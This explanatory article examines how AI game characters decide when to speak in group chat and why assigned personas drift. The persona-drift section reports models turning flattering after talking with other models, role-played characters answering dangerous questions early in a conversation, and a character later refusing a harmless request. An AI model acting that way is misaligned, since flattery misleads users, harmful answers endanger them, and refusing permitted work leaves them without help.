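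Outside games, people sometimes prefer a slower answer. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) tested delays of 2, 9 and 20 seconds in text tasks. Of the 140 participants who noticed a delay, 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing, and only 7% described it as frustrating or disruptive. WSN (2026), a student newspaper at New York University, reports that the study's 240 participants rated slower responses as more useful and intelligent. Delays are probably easier to accept in a written task because nothing else happens during the wait, whereas in a game the monster keeps attacking.

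### Working out who a remark is for

To avoid answering for Cole, Bram has to identify who is being spoken to. Fukuda, Kano and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Abilities for Addressee, Turn-change, and Next Speaker Prediction*, tested this on recordings of four-person design meetings. After each utterance, a model had to identify who the speaker was addressing and predict who would speak next, without access to what came later. The researchers used the predicted next speaker to determine whether the model had predicted a change of speaker.

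Twelve people did the same tasks on two of the meetings, which had 347 utterances in total. They watched a video that paused after each utterance. The table compares their results with those of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which received the video, sound and transcript. The last row uses F1, which penalizes both misses and false alarms.

| Task | Humans | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the speaker addressing? (accuracy) | 66.6% | 61.4% |
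| Will the speaker change? (accuracy) | 75.0% | 69.8% |
| Who will speak next? (F1) | 60.1 | 57.7 |

Always guessing that the speaker was addressing the whole group would have scored 28.4% on the first task. The people in the meetings could probably have scored higher than the human judges, who were outsiders and non-native English speakers. Even so, the judges' scores show that observers often can't tell who a remark is for, and that 100% is not a realistic target.

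The earlier conversation was by far the most useful information. Without it, Gemini's accuracy in identifying addressees fell from 61.4% to 38.3%. In a separate test, Qwen3-14B, a text-only model, kept getting better at identifying the addressee and the next speaker until it had the previous 40 utterances, about two minutes of chat in Bram's party. Fukuda and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why GPT-4o did so badly in the three-person Japanese conversations, where it received only about five utterances.

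Removing the sound and video made little difference to Gemini, but adding a written label for where the speaker was looking raised its next-speaker score from 57.7 to 62.6. The same labels raised Qwen3-14B's score from 51.1 to 67.7 in a test on ten meetings. Gemini already had the video, so it was apparently failing to extract gaze direction from it. This is encouraging for game developers because a game already tracks which way each player's character is facing and can add that to the context as text. Facing direction will be a weaker clue than gaze in a meeting, however, since a player in a fight looks at the enemy while talking to a friend.

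### How to score a character that should mostly be silent

Suppose the party sends 100 messages and Bram should answer 10 of them. Recall is the share of those 10 that Bram answers. Precision is the share of Bram's replies that were wanted. Accuracy is the share of all 100 decisions, to speak or stay silent, that were right. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of the other 90 messages that Bram leaves unanswered.

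| What Bram does | Recall | Precision | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers all 100 messages | 100% | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| Answers nothing | 0% | Undefined | 90% | 50% |
| Answers 20, including all 10 that need it | 100% | 50% | 90% | 94% |
| Answers 5, all of which need it | 50% | 100% | 95% | 75% |

Accuracy alone is misleading because silence is the right choice 90 times out of 100. A Bram that never speaks gets 90%, the same as a Bram that answers every request but also speaks ten times when it shouldn't. The Bram with the highest accuracy in the table ignores half the players' requests. Balanced accuracy corrects for how rarely a reply is needed, but it doesn't show whether ten unwanted remarks are worse than five ignored requests. That depends on the game, so it helps to look at precision and recall separately.

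In *Speak or Stay Silent*, Bhagtani, Anand and colleagues (2026) argue that existing voice assistants treat "every detected pause as an invitation to speak". They tested eight language models using balanced accuracy. Their benchmark has 120,160 decision points from workplace meetings, the sitcom *Friends* and earnings calls. At each one, a model receives the conversation so far and one participant's name, and decides whether that person should speak now. The right answer is whatever the person did in the transcript.

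The cases fall into four groups. The person speaks when somebody addresses them directly or when they are already part of the exchange, and stays silent when they are a bystander or when others mention or involve them without expecting an answer. Bram will be in the last group whenever players discuss whether to trust its directions.

The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a balanced accuracy of 60.5% to 64.5% on the three sources, and GPT-5.2 had 55.4% to 59.2%. The six open models were mostly close to 50%, the score for always giving the same answer. Most of the models spoke too much. On *Friends*, Qwen3-8B spoke every time somebody addressed its character directly, but it stayed silent in only 6% of cases where others merely mentioned or involved the character. The prompt offered silence as an option, explained when to choose it, and told the model to prefer it when unsure about a bystander.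 A model needs a way to stay silent, but these models still used it badly. Bhagtani and colleagues conclude that models need explicit training in when to speak.

Models can also speak too little. In the workplace meetings, Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed silent in 47% of cases where somebody directly addressed its participant. A developer who assumed that every model talks too much and pushed this one to speak less would make it worse.

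Three people who judged 360 of the *Friends* cases had balanced accuracies of between 60% and 66%, not far above Gemini's 60.5% on the full *Friends* test. When someone had been mentioned or involved by others but the right answer was silence, the people averaged 28%, below Gemini's 34%. The task is hard partly because the answer key follows the script, even where a different response would also be natural. In one example, Chandler tells Joey to "get there faster", and Joey gasps but says nothing, so the benchmark counts a spoken reply as wrong. The benchmark is better for measuring whether a model leans towards speaking or staying silent than for measuring how often real people would object to its choices.

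The *Friends* results also show how much Bram's precision depends on the situation. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose to speak in about 81% of the cases where the person spoke, and wrongly chose to speak in about 60% of all the cases where the person stayed silent. At those rates, Bram would answer 8 of the 10 messages that need a reply and 54 of the other 90, for a precision of 13%. When the person was a plain bystander, Gemini was wrong only 13% of the time. If Bram were a plain bystander for all 90 messages, it would therefore make 12 unwanted remarks, and its precision would be 40%. This suggests that Bram is likely to speak out of turn most often when players are talking about it or have just finished talking to it.

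### Relevant, but too early

A guide also has useful things to say that nobody asked for. Suppose Bram knows that the bridge ahead is rotten, but the party is still arguing about how to share some gold. Bram has to decide when to warn them.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Chime In?*, studied this kind of decision in 35 typed conversations among 89 people, who planned trips and events or discussed research. Afterwards, the participants wrote 384 factual messages that could have helped their group. For each message, they marked the best point for it to appear and the range of acceptable points, or said that it should not appear at all. The wording of each message was fixed, so the experiment tested only the timing.

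The researchers tested 15 models in 28 configurations. When a model could read the whole conversation first, it placed 57.8% of the messages at a point that at least one participant had marked as ideal. When the conversation arrived one turn at a time and the model had to decide live, as Bram must, the figure fell to 19.0%. Letting it see five turns ahead raised this only to 22.4%. People who had not been in the conversations chose an ideal point 23.7% of the time when they also decided live.

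Individual models varied widely around the average. The best configuration, Gemini 3.6 Flash with reasoning, scored 32.8%, which is above the human figure, while the weakest scored 6.2%. The participants agreed unanimously on the ideal point for only 30% of the messages, although 77% had at least one point that everyone found acceptable.

When the models were wrong, they were usually too early. In the live test, they placed 46.4% of messages too early for any participant to accept, and only 1.0% too late. People deciding live were too early 39.7% of the time. On average, the models spoke 27% of the way through a conversation, while the participants had placed the messages about halfway through.

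The models' written reasoning suggests that they speak when a message is relevant, without considering whether to wait. Wang and colleagues used another language model to classify the reasons the models gave when they spoke. In 92.8% of cases the only reason was that the message was relevant, and in 0.14% the model explicitly weighed waiting for a later moment. For example, when somebody says "bridge" during the argument about gold, Bram immediately explains that the bridge is rotten instead of waiting until the party sets off.

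Trips and research discussions leave more room for delay than a game does. The messages had a median length of 67 words, and the participants judged the timing afterwards. A game character's remarks are shorter, and events in the game can make them useless. A warning about the bridge might annoy the party if it comes during the argument, but it is useless once Cole is in the river.

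## How can a character decide whether to speak?

A character can decide whether to speak if the developer adds a step before the reply that lets the character stay silent. A language model or ordinary game code can make that choice, or the player can make it by pressing a key to talk to the character. Researchers have tried several of the language-model methods in Mafia and Werewolf, two versions of a party game in which a secret minority lies to the other players, who discuss their suspicions and vote somebody out each round. Either talking too much or staying silent makes a player look suspicious.

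### A separate scheduler

In *Time to Talk*, Eckhaus, Berger and Stanovsky (2025) built an AI player for typed games of Mafia that uses separate language model calls to decide whether to speak and to write the message. The first call, the scheduler, gives the model the rules, the chat history with the time of each message, and the current time. The model must answer with a marker for "wait" or "send". If it answers "wait", the program repeats the call later with the updated chat. If it answers "send", a second call writes the message.

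The scheduler's instructions depend on how much the character has been talking. In a conversation with n active participants, an equal share of the messages is 1/n. The character is encouraged to be as talkative as the others if it has sent less than that, and told to let them have their turn if it has sent more.

An equal share of the messages suits a Mafia player better than a guide. In Bram's party of four, it would mean about 33 messages from Bram for every 100 from the players. If only 10 of those 100 need an answer, at least 23 of Bram's messages would be unwanted. A developer could keep the mechanism but set a much lower target.

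Eckhaus and colleagues ran 21 games with a total of 64 human players and one AI player in each game. The AI sent 211 of the 2,558 messages. During each round of open discussion, the AI averaged 4.28 messages and a human averaged 4.54, with similar gaps between messages. The model was Llama 3.1 8B, which was small for its time, so a believable pace doesn't require a powerful model.

The human players knew that one participant was an AI, and 59.6% of their guesses afterwards about which one were right. Random guesses would have been right only about 15% of the time, since each person had about seven others to choose from. Eckhaus and colleagues still take the result as a sign that the timing was fairly human. Players may have recognised the AI by its wording. Its messages averaged 10.7 words, against 4.2 for humans, and a simple classifier could tell the two apart almost perfectly. Once they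 knew which player was the AI, the humans rated its timing 3.19 out of 5 and its resemblance to a human 2.63.

The experiment didn't include a version without the scheduler or without the changing instructions, so we can't tell how much either contributed. Another weakness of the design is that the scheduler chooses to speak before anyone knows what the character will say. In an example from the paper, the AI announces at the start of a game that it is still thinking about somebody's name. Eleven seconds later it posts that it doesn't know its thoughts yet, and another player teases it for still thinking when the game has just begun.

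### Bids and private thoughts

When several AI characters share a conversation, they can compete for the next turn. *Beyond What to Say* (Tanaka, Uchiyama and colleagues, 2026) describes *Werewolf Arena* (2024) as a system in which AI players bid to speak. In a simple auction, each character would give a number for how much it wants to speak, and the highest bidder would go next. That would stop two characters from starting at once. But Ana, Cole and Mei don't submit bids, so Bram would have nobody to bid against. The developer would have to set a minimum bid instead, which would make the auction much like a scheduler.

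Tanaka and colleagues point out that neither a bid nor the scheduler in *Time to Talk* takes into account anything specific the character might say. Their system, built for Werewolf, first generates something the character could say and then judges whether the character should say it. They adapted it from the Inner Thoughts framework, which other researchers designed for friendly group conversation.

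The process starts when someone posts a message or when nobody has spoken for ten seconds. The program retrieves up to three relevant notes or earlier thoughts. The model then writes one quick reaction and three more considered thoughts, each a short plan for a remark. It scores each thought from 1 to 5 for how strongly the character should express it now. The scoring instructions cover the thought's relevance, its fit with the flow of conversation, its timing, and game concerns such as the risk of revealing a secret.

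Finally, the model classifies the turn. If somebody expects the character to answer, it always speaks. Otherwise, its highest-scoring considered thought must reach at least 4.0 if the turn is open to anyone, or 4.3 if the turn belongs to somebody else. When no considered thought scores high enough, the program sometimes uses the quick reaction so that the character isn't too quiet.

Suppose Bram used this system when Ana said "Great jump, genius." Bram's thoughts might include thanking Ana, scored 2, and telling Cole about a ladder, scored 4.1. Because the turn belongs to Cole, Bram would say neither. If everyone then went quiet for ten seconds, the turn would be open, and the ladder thought would score high enough for Bram to say it. But if the model wrongly identified Bram as the person Ana was addressing, no minimum score would apply. Bram would have to speak, and might well thank Ana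 if the model had also failed to detect the sarcasm.

To test the system, Tanaka and colleagues recorded 60 Werewolf games played entirely by AI characters. Half the games used the scored thoughts. The other half used a simpler version that kept only the turn classification. There, a character answered when expected to, stayed silent when the turn belonged to somebody else, and had a 30% chance of speaking when the turn was open. Ten people each watched six games, replayed at their original speed.

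The viewers rated the timing 3.9 out of 7 with scored thoughts and 3.3 without. Scored thoughts also averaged higher on the other five questions, but none of the differences was statistically significant. When asked which version seemed more natural, four viewers chose the simpler one, three chose scored thoughts and three called it a tie. With only ten viewers, the experiment could easily have missed a real improvement, but so far scoring thoughts has not clearly beaten a weighted coin toss. Scoring thoughts also changes what the characters say, so even a clear improvement might not have been due to timing.

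The most common complaint about the scored thoughts was that characters didn't answer direct questions, which the rules should have prevented. Tanaka and colleagues think delay was the cause. Their system needs five model calls to produce a remark, while the simpler version needs two, so the moment to answer may have passed. They suggest a shorter route for questions addressed to the character. If Mei typed "Bram, which way?", the program could skip the scoring and write a reply.

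### Training on examples of silence

A developer can train the model to decide when to speak instead of relying on a prompt. The When2Speak dataset contains 216,799 examples, each with up to eight recent messages from a group conversation and a label for whether the AI should speak or stay silent. Nama and colleagues trained several models on it and measured how often each one spoke when it should have been silent (the false interruption rate) and how often it was silent when it should have spoken (the missed intervention rate).

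Training cut Llama 3.1 8B's false interruption rate from 73.1% to 4.4% but raised its missed intervention rate from 12.8% to 52.1%. Further training with rewards brought the rates to 22.7% and 18.6%, respectively. The table applies these rates to 100 party messages, 10 of which need a reply from Bram.

| Version of the model | Needed replies Bram gives | Unwanted remarks | Share of Bram's remarks that are wanted |
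|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 8.7 of 10 | 66 | 12% |
| Trained on examples | 4.8 of 10 | 4 | 55% |
| Trained on examples, then with rewards | 8.1 of 10 | 20 | 28% |

Training on the examples made the model too quiet because silence is the right answer in most of them, and ordinary training treats speaking out of turn and wrongly staying silent as equally bad. The two smallest models in the study, with about one billion and three billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), learned never to speak.

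In the reward stage, the model tried several answers to each example, and each answer received a score. Nama and colleagues designed the scores to reflect the different harms of interrupting and of missing a chance to help. They also made half the examples in each batch moments when the model should speak, because without that balance it quickly stopped speaking altogether.

Which trained version is better depends on the game. If a missed warning can kill the party, it may be worth accepting 20 unwanted remarks to get eight useful ones. In a slow game about exploring with friends, players might prefer the quieter Bram and call it by name when they need it.

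After training, model size made little difference. A model with four billion parameters scored a macro-F1 of 0.737, while one with 70 billion scored 0.747. A studio could therefore use a small trained model as the scheduler and a larger one to write Bram's lines. The results also support keeping the two jobs separate. Llama 3.1 8B missed 52% of the moments to speak when Nama and colleagues trained it to write a single "speak" marker, and 77% when they trained it to write the whole reply.

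It is unclear how well any of this would carry over to a game. Language models wrote the conversations, so the trained models are imitating another model's timing. The AI in those conversations mostly supplies facts, corrects mistakes and sums up what others have said, and none of the conversations involve combat. Eight messages would also cover only about 24 seconds of chat in Bram's party, which is little context for working out who a remark is for.

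### When characters answer each other

A second AI character creates a new problem because the two characters can keep replying to each other. Suppose a talkative merchant joins the party. Bram greets the merchant, the merchant thanks Bram, Bram replies to the thanks, and the two carry on while Ana, Cole and Mei try to plan an attack. Each reply is a reasonable response to the one before it, so a check on individual replies may never stop the exchange.

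*Bounded Autonomy* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a commercial multiplayer game deals with this. Every character in the game belongs to a player who is online, and it talks and acts on its own unless its owner steps in. The characters run on Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025. Each character considers a new action every 40 seconds, and whenever something happens that it could respond to.

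The game ranks what a character could respond to. Anything from a player comes first, including a "whisper", a short hint about what the character should do next, such as complimenting somebody's recent achievement. Replies to other characters and to events come next. A character starts something of its own only when nothing else is waiting. If several characters are waiting for a reply, the character answers the one it has the strongest relationship with, and the game breaks ties at random.

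A lock prevents overlapping speech. While a character is talking, the game rejects every new assignment for it except a whisper from a player. The game also checks recent lines and suppresses near-duplicates. A lock like this would stop Bram from starting a second remark in the middle of the first, but it wouldn't stop Bram and the merchant from taking turns indefinitely.

For that, Guo and colleagues use a decay rule, which makes each further reply less likely than the last. The game gives every event a depth, s. A character's own spontaneous action has depth 1, the first reply to it has depth 2, the reply to that has depth 3, and so on. The chance that another reply follows is

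P(s) = max(0, 1 − 0.2(s − 1)).

The chance falls by 20 percentage points with each reply and reaches zero at depth 6. Multiplying the chances along the chain gives the probability that it ends at each depth.

| Depth of the latest event | Chance of another reply | Chance that the chain ends here |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 20% |
| 3 | 60% | 32% |
| 4 | 40% | 28.8% |
| 5 | 20% | 15.4% |
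| 6 | 0% | 3.8% |

For example, a chain has a 0.8 probability of getting past depth 2 and then a 0.4 probability of stopping at depth 3, so the probability that it ends at depth 3 is 0.32. The expected final depth of a chain is about 3.5. If Bram's greeting to the merchant had depth 1, the typical exchange would be the greeting and two or three replies.

Guo and colleagues tested the rule with five characters in one room, starting each trial by making one character address another. They ran 20 trials with the rule and 20 without it, and stopped any chain that reached depth 10. Without the rule, all 20 trials reached that limit, so we don't know how long the characters would have continued. With the rule, all 20 ended on their own, at an average depth of 4.4 and never beyond 6. The share of events that characters started themselves, instead of as part of a chain, rose from 61.5% to 77.3%.

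In a follow-up, the researchers changed which characters were talking and replaced a debate with a friendly discussion of common interests. The rule again ended every chain, with average depths of 3.9 to 4.5. All the averages are above the 3.5 that the formula predicts for a single chain, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

A more plausible explanation is that several characters replied to the same remark, though this is only an inference. One event would then start several chains, and a trial's depth would be that of its longest chain. The longest of three independent chains would average about 4.4, but three is a guess chosen to fit the result. Checking it would require the record of who replied to whom.

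The trials measured only whether characters stopped answering each other. They did not test whether a character gives a human player a timely or suitable answer. In a separate test, a judge decided that 26 of 30 whispers had moved the character at least partly in the intended direction, but a whisper is a player's hint to their own character, not a remark in a group conversation.

The decay rule is unsuitable for conversations with players. If every line between Mei and Bram added one to the depth, Bram would become less likely to answer her with each line, and at depth 6 it would ignore even a direct question. In the game that Guo and colleagues describe, a player's input resets the depth to 0. Bram's developer would need to do the same whenever a player speaks to Bram.

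### Talk keys and interruption rules

Two commercial games avoid much of the problem by asking players to press a key to talk to a character. One is Fortnite, whose owner, Epic Games, lets people build their own games inside it and add AI characters. Epic Games' *Add an NPC to a Conversation in Unreal Editor for Fortnite* describes how to put several players and a character in one voice channel. The creator's code chooses which character the talk key addresses. Ana could then tease Cole without pressing the key, and Bram would have no reason to reply.

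Fortnite also lets the creator choose what happens when a player talks to a character that is already answering. Epic Games' *persona interruption rule* defines three options. Suppose Bram is explaining a long route when Mei asks, "Which door first?"

- With *IgnoreUntilFinished*, Bram finishes the explanation and ignores Mei's question, so she has to ask again.
- With *InterruptOnPromptStart*, Bram stops as soon as Mei starts talking to it. This is how a polite person might behave, but Bram then goes quiet while the model prepares an answer.
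- With *InterruptOnResponseStart*, Bram keeps explaining until the answer to Mei is ready, then switches to it. There is no silent gap, but Bram talks over Mei's question and may spend several more seconds on directions she no longer wants.

The best choice depends partly on how slow the model is. Stopping immediately does little harm if an answer takes one second, but if it takes eight, players may think Bram has broken. Fortnite (2026) warned in April that the characters' response times were slower than it expected them to be in the final release.

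The interruption rule also applies when a creator's code tells a character to speak. According to Epic Games, the request fails if the rule blocks it. With *IgnoreUntilFinished*, a warning about a rotten bridge could fail because Bram was in the middle of an anecdote. The creator would have to write code that retries the warning, but only if the party has not already crossed the bridge.

The battle royale game *PUBG* simplified the situation further. On June 17, 2026, its maker, KRAFTON, began a two-week beta of Ella, an AI teammate from its PUBG Ally project. According to PUBG's *Patch Notes* (2026), each player formed a team of two with Ella and could not use voice chat with other players. The player held down a key to talk and released it to send the message.

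With no other player in the conversation, a mistake like Bram's thank-you to Ana could not happen. Releasing the key also marks the end of the player's turn, so Ella doesn't have to infer it from a pause.

Ella still has to decide when to speak unprompted. In an interview published by NVIDIA, which supplied much of the technology, KRAFTON's developers say the language model runs when the player speaks or when something happens in the game. Separate rules control movement, aiming and immediate combat reactions, so Ella can shoot back without waiting for the model.

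The developers had tried cloud-hosted models, but the responses often felt too slow for a team in a fight. They used a model with two billion parameters that runs on the player's own computer, and players in their tests valued its quick responses. But the mode required an NVIDIA RTX graphics card. If Ella still seemed slow, PUBG advised players to lower their graphics settings.

Bram could use methods from both games without giving up group conversation. When a player presses the talk key, the game would call the model for a reply. When the party approaches the rotten bridge, a rule in the game code would trigger a warning. Only the remaining messages, such as "Well, this is going badly," would go to a scheduler. Players would have to remember the key, though, and someone with both hands busy in a fight may shout Bram's name instead.

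### Calls, delays and too much silence

A scheduler adds less computation than it first appears to, because it prevents many replies that the game would otherwise generate. Suppose the party posts 20 lines a minute and Bram should speak twice. Replying to every line takes 20 model calls, each producing a full reply. Checking every line with a scheduler takes 20 short calls, plus two longer ones for Bram's replies. The scheduler in *Time to Talk* can write at most seven tokens (small pieces of text) per check, although the model still has to process the whole context each time.

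Scored thoughts require far more calls. If every line triggered the system that Tanaka and colleagues built, the first four calls would each run 20 times a minute and the fifth only the two times Bram spoke, for a total of 82. At one second per call, Bram would also start each remark five seconds late. Two more lines might appear in that time, and each would trigger the process again.

A developer can remove most of the scheduler's delay by running it while another model writes Bram's reply. If the scheduler chooses silence, the game discards the reply. The studio still pays for each discarded reply, an expense it would avoid by running the scheduler first.

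Some delays in these studies were deliberate. To pass for a human, the Mafia player imitated typing by waiting one second for every word in its message, which adds about 11 seconds to a message of average length. Players already know that Bram is an AI character, so Mei gains nothing from waiting 11 seconds to learn which door is safe. Delays can also be unfair in a multiplayer game. Luo and colleagues recommend checking whether delays give players unequal opportunities, as they might if Bram answered Mei at once and Cole only after the fight.

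Too much silence is harder for a studio to notice than too much talking. Players complain when Bram interrupts, and the unwanted remark appears in the log. If Bram misses a question, the log shows only the question, and the player may assume that the character can't answer and stop asking. A studio that adjusts the scheduler according to complaints will probably keep making Bram quieter. The studio could find some of the missed questions by counting how often a player uses Bram's name and gets no reply, but it would still miss the times when Bram should have offered help that the player didn't know to ask for.

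## Why does a character's assigned personality fade during a long conversation?

An assigned personality fades because the system prompt is only one influence on each reply. The growing conversation, the latest messages and the habits the model learned in training also shape the reply, often in ways that conflict with the prompt.

Persona drift is a character's gradual departure, in any direction, from its assigned persona during a conversation. A developer can detect it by making the same remark to the character at the start and again later, then comparing the replies. Suppose Bram's system prompt describes a warm old mountain guide who speaks in short sentences and compares everything to his goats. An hour into the game, Mei says, "I fell again."

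| Bram's reply | What has happened |
|---|---|
| "My best goat fell there twice. Keep left." | No drift |
| "I'm sorry to hear that! Here are some tips for improving your jumps." | Bram has faded towards a generic assistant |
| "Splat! Nine out of ten, genius." | Bram has picked up the players' manner |

Neither kind of drift has to be hostile. The assistant's reply is polite, and Mei might enjoy the joke. Why a friendly character starts insulting people is a separate question. Some tests look for only one kind of drift. The scoring guide in *DynSess* (2026), a framework for evaluating role-play, describes character drift as a gradual slide into a generic AI tone, so scorers using it might miss a Bram that had started to talk like Ana.

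Asking a character about itself is a poor way to test whether its personality has faded. In *Stable Personas* (2026), models playing assigned personas described themselves in much the same way throughout a conversation, while ratings of their behaviour showed the stronger personas weakening. The effect was small, with changes over the conversation accounting for only 1.3% of the variation in those ratings. Still, Bram could keep claiming to be a mountain guide after it had stopped talking like one. *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026) distinguishes this drift from inconsistency between sessions. Bram might be cheerful throughout Monday's game and gloomy throughout Tuesday's without drifting in either.

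### An early measurement

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B, a Meta model from 2023, talk to each other for eight rounds. One copy played the user and the other was the agent being tested, and each had its own system prompt. The researchers wrote 100 prompts, each with a test question and a short program to score the answer from 0 to 1. For an agent told to reply only in French, for example, the program estimated the probability that the answer was in French.

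After each conversation, the researchers went back to every round, replaced the user's message with the test question, and had the agent answer it. These answers never entered the conversation, so the test could not affect it. Averaged over 200 conversations, the agent followed its system prompt significantly less over the eight rounds, and GPT-3.5 also drifted from its prompt.

Both models are now very old, and only one of the five categories of prompt concerned the agent's character. The others covered things like languages, answer formats and memorised facts. The study showed that instructions can lose their effect quickly, but it provides little evidence of how long warmth or a sense of humour would last in a current model.

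### Share of words and share of attention

The simplest explanation for drift is that the system prompt makes up a smaller share of the context as the conversation grows. A 500-word prompt is half of a 1,000-word context but only 2.5% of a 20,000-word one, which Bram's party would reach after about two hours of chat.

The prompt has not necessarily lost 95% of its influence, because a model can give some tokens much more weight than others. Each time it produces a token, it uses a mechanism called attention to calculate a weight for every token already in the context. These weights determine how much each token contributes to the next step, so a few words about goats in the system prompt may count for more than a thousand words of chat about treasure.

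Li and colleagues measured how much attention went to the system prompt in one small part of a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The prompt's share stayed roughly level while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply between turns. If the model had spread its attention evenly, the share would have shrunk with every word of the reply. The researchers' mathematical explanation, for a simplified model, is that the text a model generates stays close to the prompt in its internal representation, while another speaker's words introduce something new. If that is right, a long story from Bram would weaken Bram's persona less than the same number of words from Cole.

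The measurement showed only that the model's attention to the prompt and its obedience to it fell together. To test whether one caused the other, the researchers designed a fix called split-softmax, which directly increases attention to the prompt. If π is the total attention on the prompt, the method replaces it with π^k, where k is between 0 and 1, and scales down the attention on everything else to compensate. With π = 0.04 and k = 0.5, the prompt's share rises from 4% to 20%, and the share for the rest of the context falls from 96% to 80%.

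Split-softmax made the agent steadier, which supports the idea that attention contributes to drift. But stronger settings also lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge. For the same drop in that score, split-softmax worked at least as well overall as repeating the system prompt, although repetition did better in the later rounds. A studio could use split-softmax only with a model it runs itself, because the method changes calculations inside the model.

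### How other speakers pull a character away

Recent turns also give the model a pattern to continue. Li and colleagues tested for this by asking their agent the question paired with its partner's system prompt. The agent gradually adopted the partner's instructions, which it had never seen and could only have picked up from how the partner talked. For example, an agent might become more joyful if its partner had been told to be joyful. But agents also drifted when the partner had no system prompt, so imitating a competing instruction can't be the whole cause.

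In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) studied where long conversations between models end up. They ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics and converted each reply into a list of 384 numbers, with similar replies getting similar numbers. They could then treat each reply as a point in space and each conversation as a path through those points.

First, each model debated a copy of itself. The paths began close together and then separated, and each model settled in its own region across topics. Ko and Geiping call these regions attractors. The same regions appeared when the researchers repeated some of the debates and when they replaced the opposing sides with two neutral participants. The regions matched recognisable habits. Claude 4.5 Haiku, for example, tended to comment on the conversation itself, while Grok 4.1 stayed combative.

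The researchers then paired different models and measured how far each one moved towards its partner. A score of 0 means the model ended where it would have ended with a copy of itself, and 1 means it moved the whole distance to its partner's usual endpoint. GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.665, and Claude 4.5 Haiku averaged 0.266. When two different models talked, their final replies were on average 23.6% closer together than when each model talked to a copy of itself.

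Models that talked with Claude 4.5 Haiku began to comment on the conversation more, and models that talked with GPT-4o mini became more flattering. Besides becoming more like their partners, the models changed a lot in ways unrelated to how those partners usually behaved by the end of a conversation.

If Bram and the merchant run on different models, a long exchange could therefore make Bram more flattering, even though neither system prompt mentions flattery. The size of the change would depend on the pair of models. This is an extrapolation, since the debaters in the study were defending positions and had no assigned personalities. The study also doesn't show how much three human players would change a model's behavior.

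### Falling back on the assistant

Before anyone writes a system prompt for Bram, the model's developer has trained it to behave as a helpful assistant. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) found that models playing characters tend to return to that behavior. The researchers had seven models play eight fictional characters, including Gaston from *Beauty and the Beast*, the computer HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat, in conversations of more than 100 rounds. They cut each conversation at ten points and asked the same test questions at each point. An LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's replies, rated how well the models stayed in character.

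The characters' knowledge and style became less faithful to their personas, and they stayed in character less consistently. Their personality questionnaire results became less like the character's expected traits and more like the results of the same model with no persona. Wording typical of the characters became rarer, while phrases such as "As an AI" became more common. By the end, the researchers' software found 41% fewer patterns that distinguished a character's answers from those of the model with no persona.

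The topic of conversation also affected how quickly the characters' personalities faded. In half the conversations, the user interviewed the character about itself, for example by asking for its favourite book. In the other half, the user made ordinary requests, such as a recipe for shortbread, and the personalities faded faster. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for the number of tokens, so length alone didn't explain it. No conversation overflowed the model's context either. This is a problem for a guide like Bram, because players mostly want practical help.

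This kind of fading can make a character safer. At the start of a conversation, models playing a character were more likely to answer dangerous questions than models with no assigned character. Asked how to hurt somebody, a model playing Lestat first talked about pressure points, but after 102 rounds it refused. Another character eventually refused a harmless request to help stage a massacre for a television show. In a game, the same change could make a bandit chief unwilling to discuss an ambush.

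Larger models lost less of their character, but even the largest in the study lost some. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) suggests that training models to give agreeable, socially expected answers may add to the problem, particularly for personas that depart from those expectations. A rude blacksmith could then change more than Bram, whose friendliness already resembles the assistant's. Bram might stop mentioning its goats and speaking in short sentences but stay kind, so the developer might take longer to notice the change.

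*Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible reason why the assistant remains when a persona fades. The researchers used a tool that separates a model's internal activity into components, many of which can be labelled by what they do. In the small model Gemma 3 4B, they compared the ordinary assistant with four role-played personas: a janitor, a teacher, a factory robot and a dog called Poppy. The personas kept a core of components associated with the assistant and added others for style and subject matter. Strengthening certain components could bring the assistant back even after the persona had begun to speak. Characters in stories the model wrote lacked this core.

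On this account, Bram is the assistant with a mountain guide's traits added, and when those traits fade, the assistant remains. However, the experiment used replies of only 50 tokens, so it shows how the model constructs a persona but doesn't show the persona fading.

### The Assistant Axis

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to measure how close a model is to its usual assistant persona while it talks. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces thousands of numbers, called activations, which can be treated as a position in a space with thousands of dimensions. The researchers studied three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) and looked for the direction in this space that leads towards the assistant persona.

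1. They drew up 275 roles, including a consultant, a gamer and a ghost, and wrote five system prompts for each.
2. They asked every role the same 240 questions, such as how it views people who take credit for others' work. This gave 1,200 replies per role.
3. An LLM judge removed replies that did not express the role well enough.
4. They averaged the activations over each role's remaining replies to get one position per role. They did the same for the model when it was behaving as its normal self.
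5. They subtracted the average position of the fully played roles from the assistant's position. The result is the Assistant Axis, a direction that points from a typical character to the assistant.

A separate analysis found that the main direction along which the roles differed was very similar in all three models. Bards and ghosts tended to be at one end, and evaluators and consultants at the other.

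The researchers pushed the models along the direction to check that it affects behaviour. When given the role of a debugger, Qwen normally gave its name as Qwen. After a push away from the assistant, it called itself Alex Carter and claimed more than a decade of experience as a software developer. Stronger pushes often produced mystical, theatrical speech.

The researchers then measured movement along the axis in conversations of up to 15 turns, with other language models playing the users. The models stayed near the assistant end of the axis when helping with coding and writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The pattern was clearer when the researchers sorted individual messages by their effect.

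| Messages that kept the model near the assistant | Messages that moved it away |
|---|---|
| Limited tasks, such as writing a checklist | Pressure to reflect on its own nature |
| Technical questions | Demands to describe what an experience feels like |
| Requests to edit or refine something | Requests to write in a particular voice |
| Practical how-to questions | Emotional confessions |

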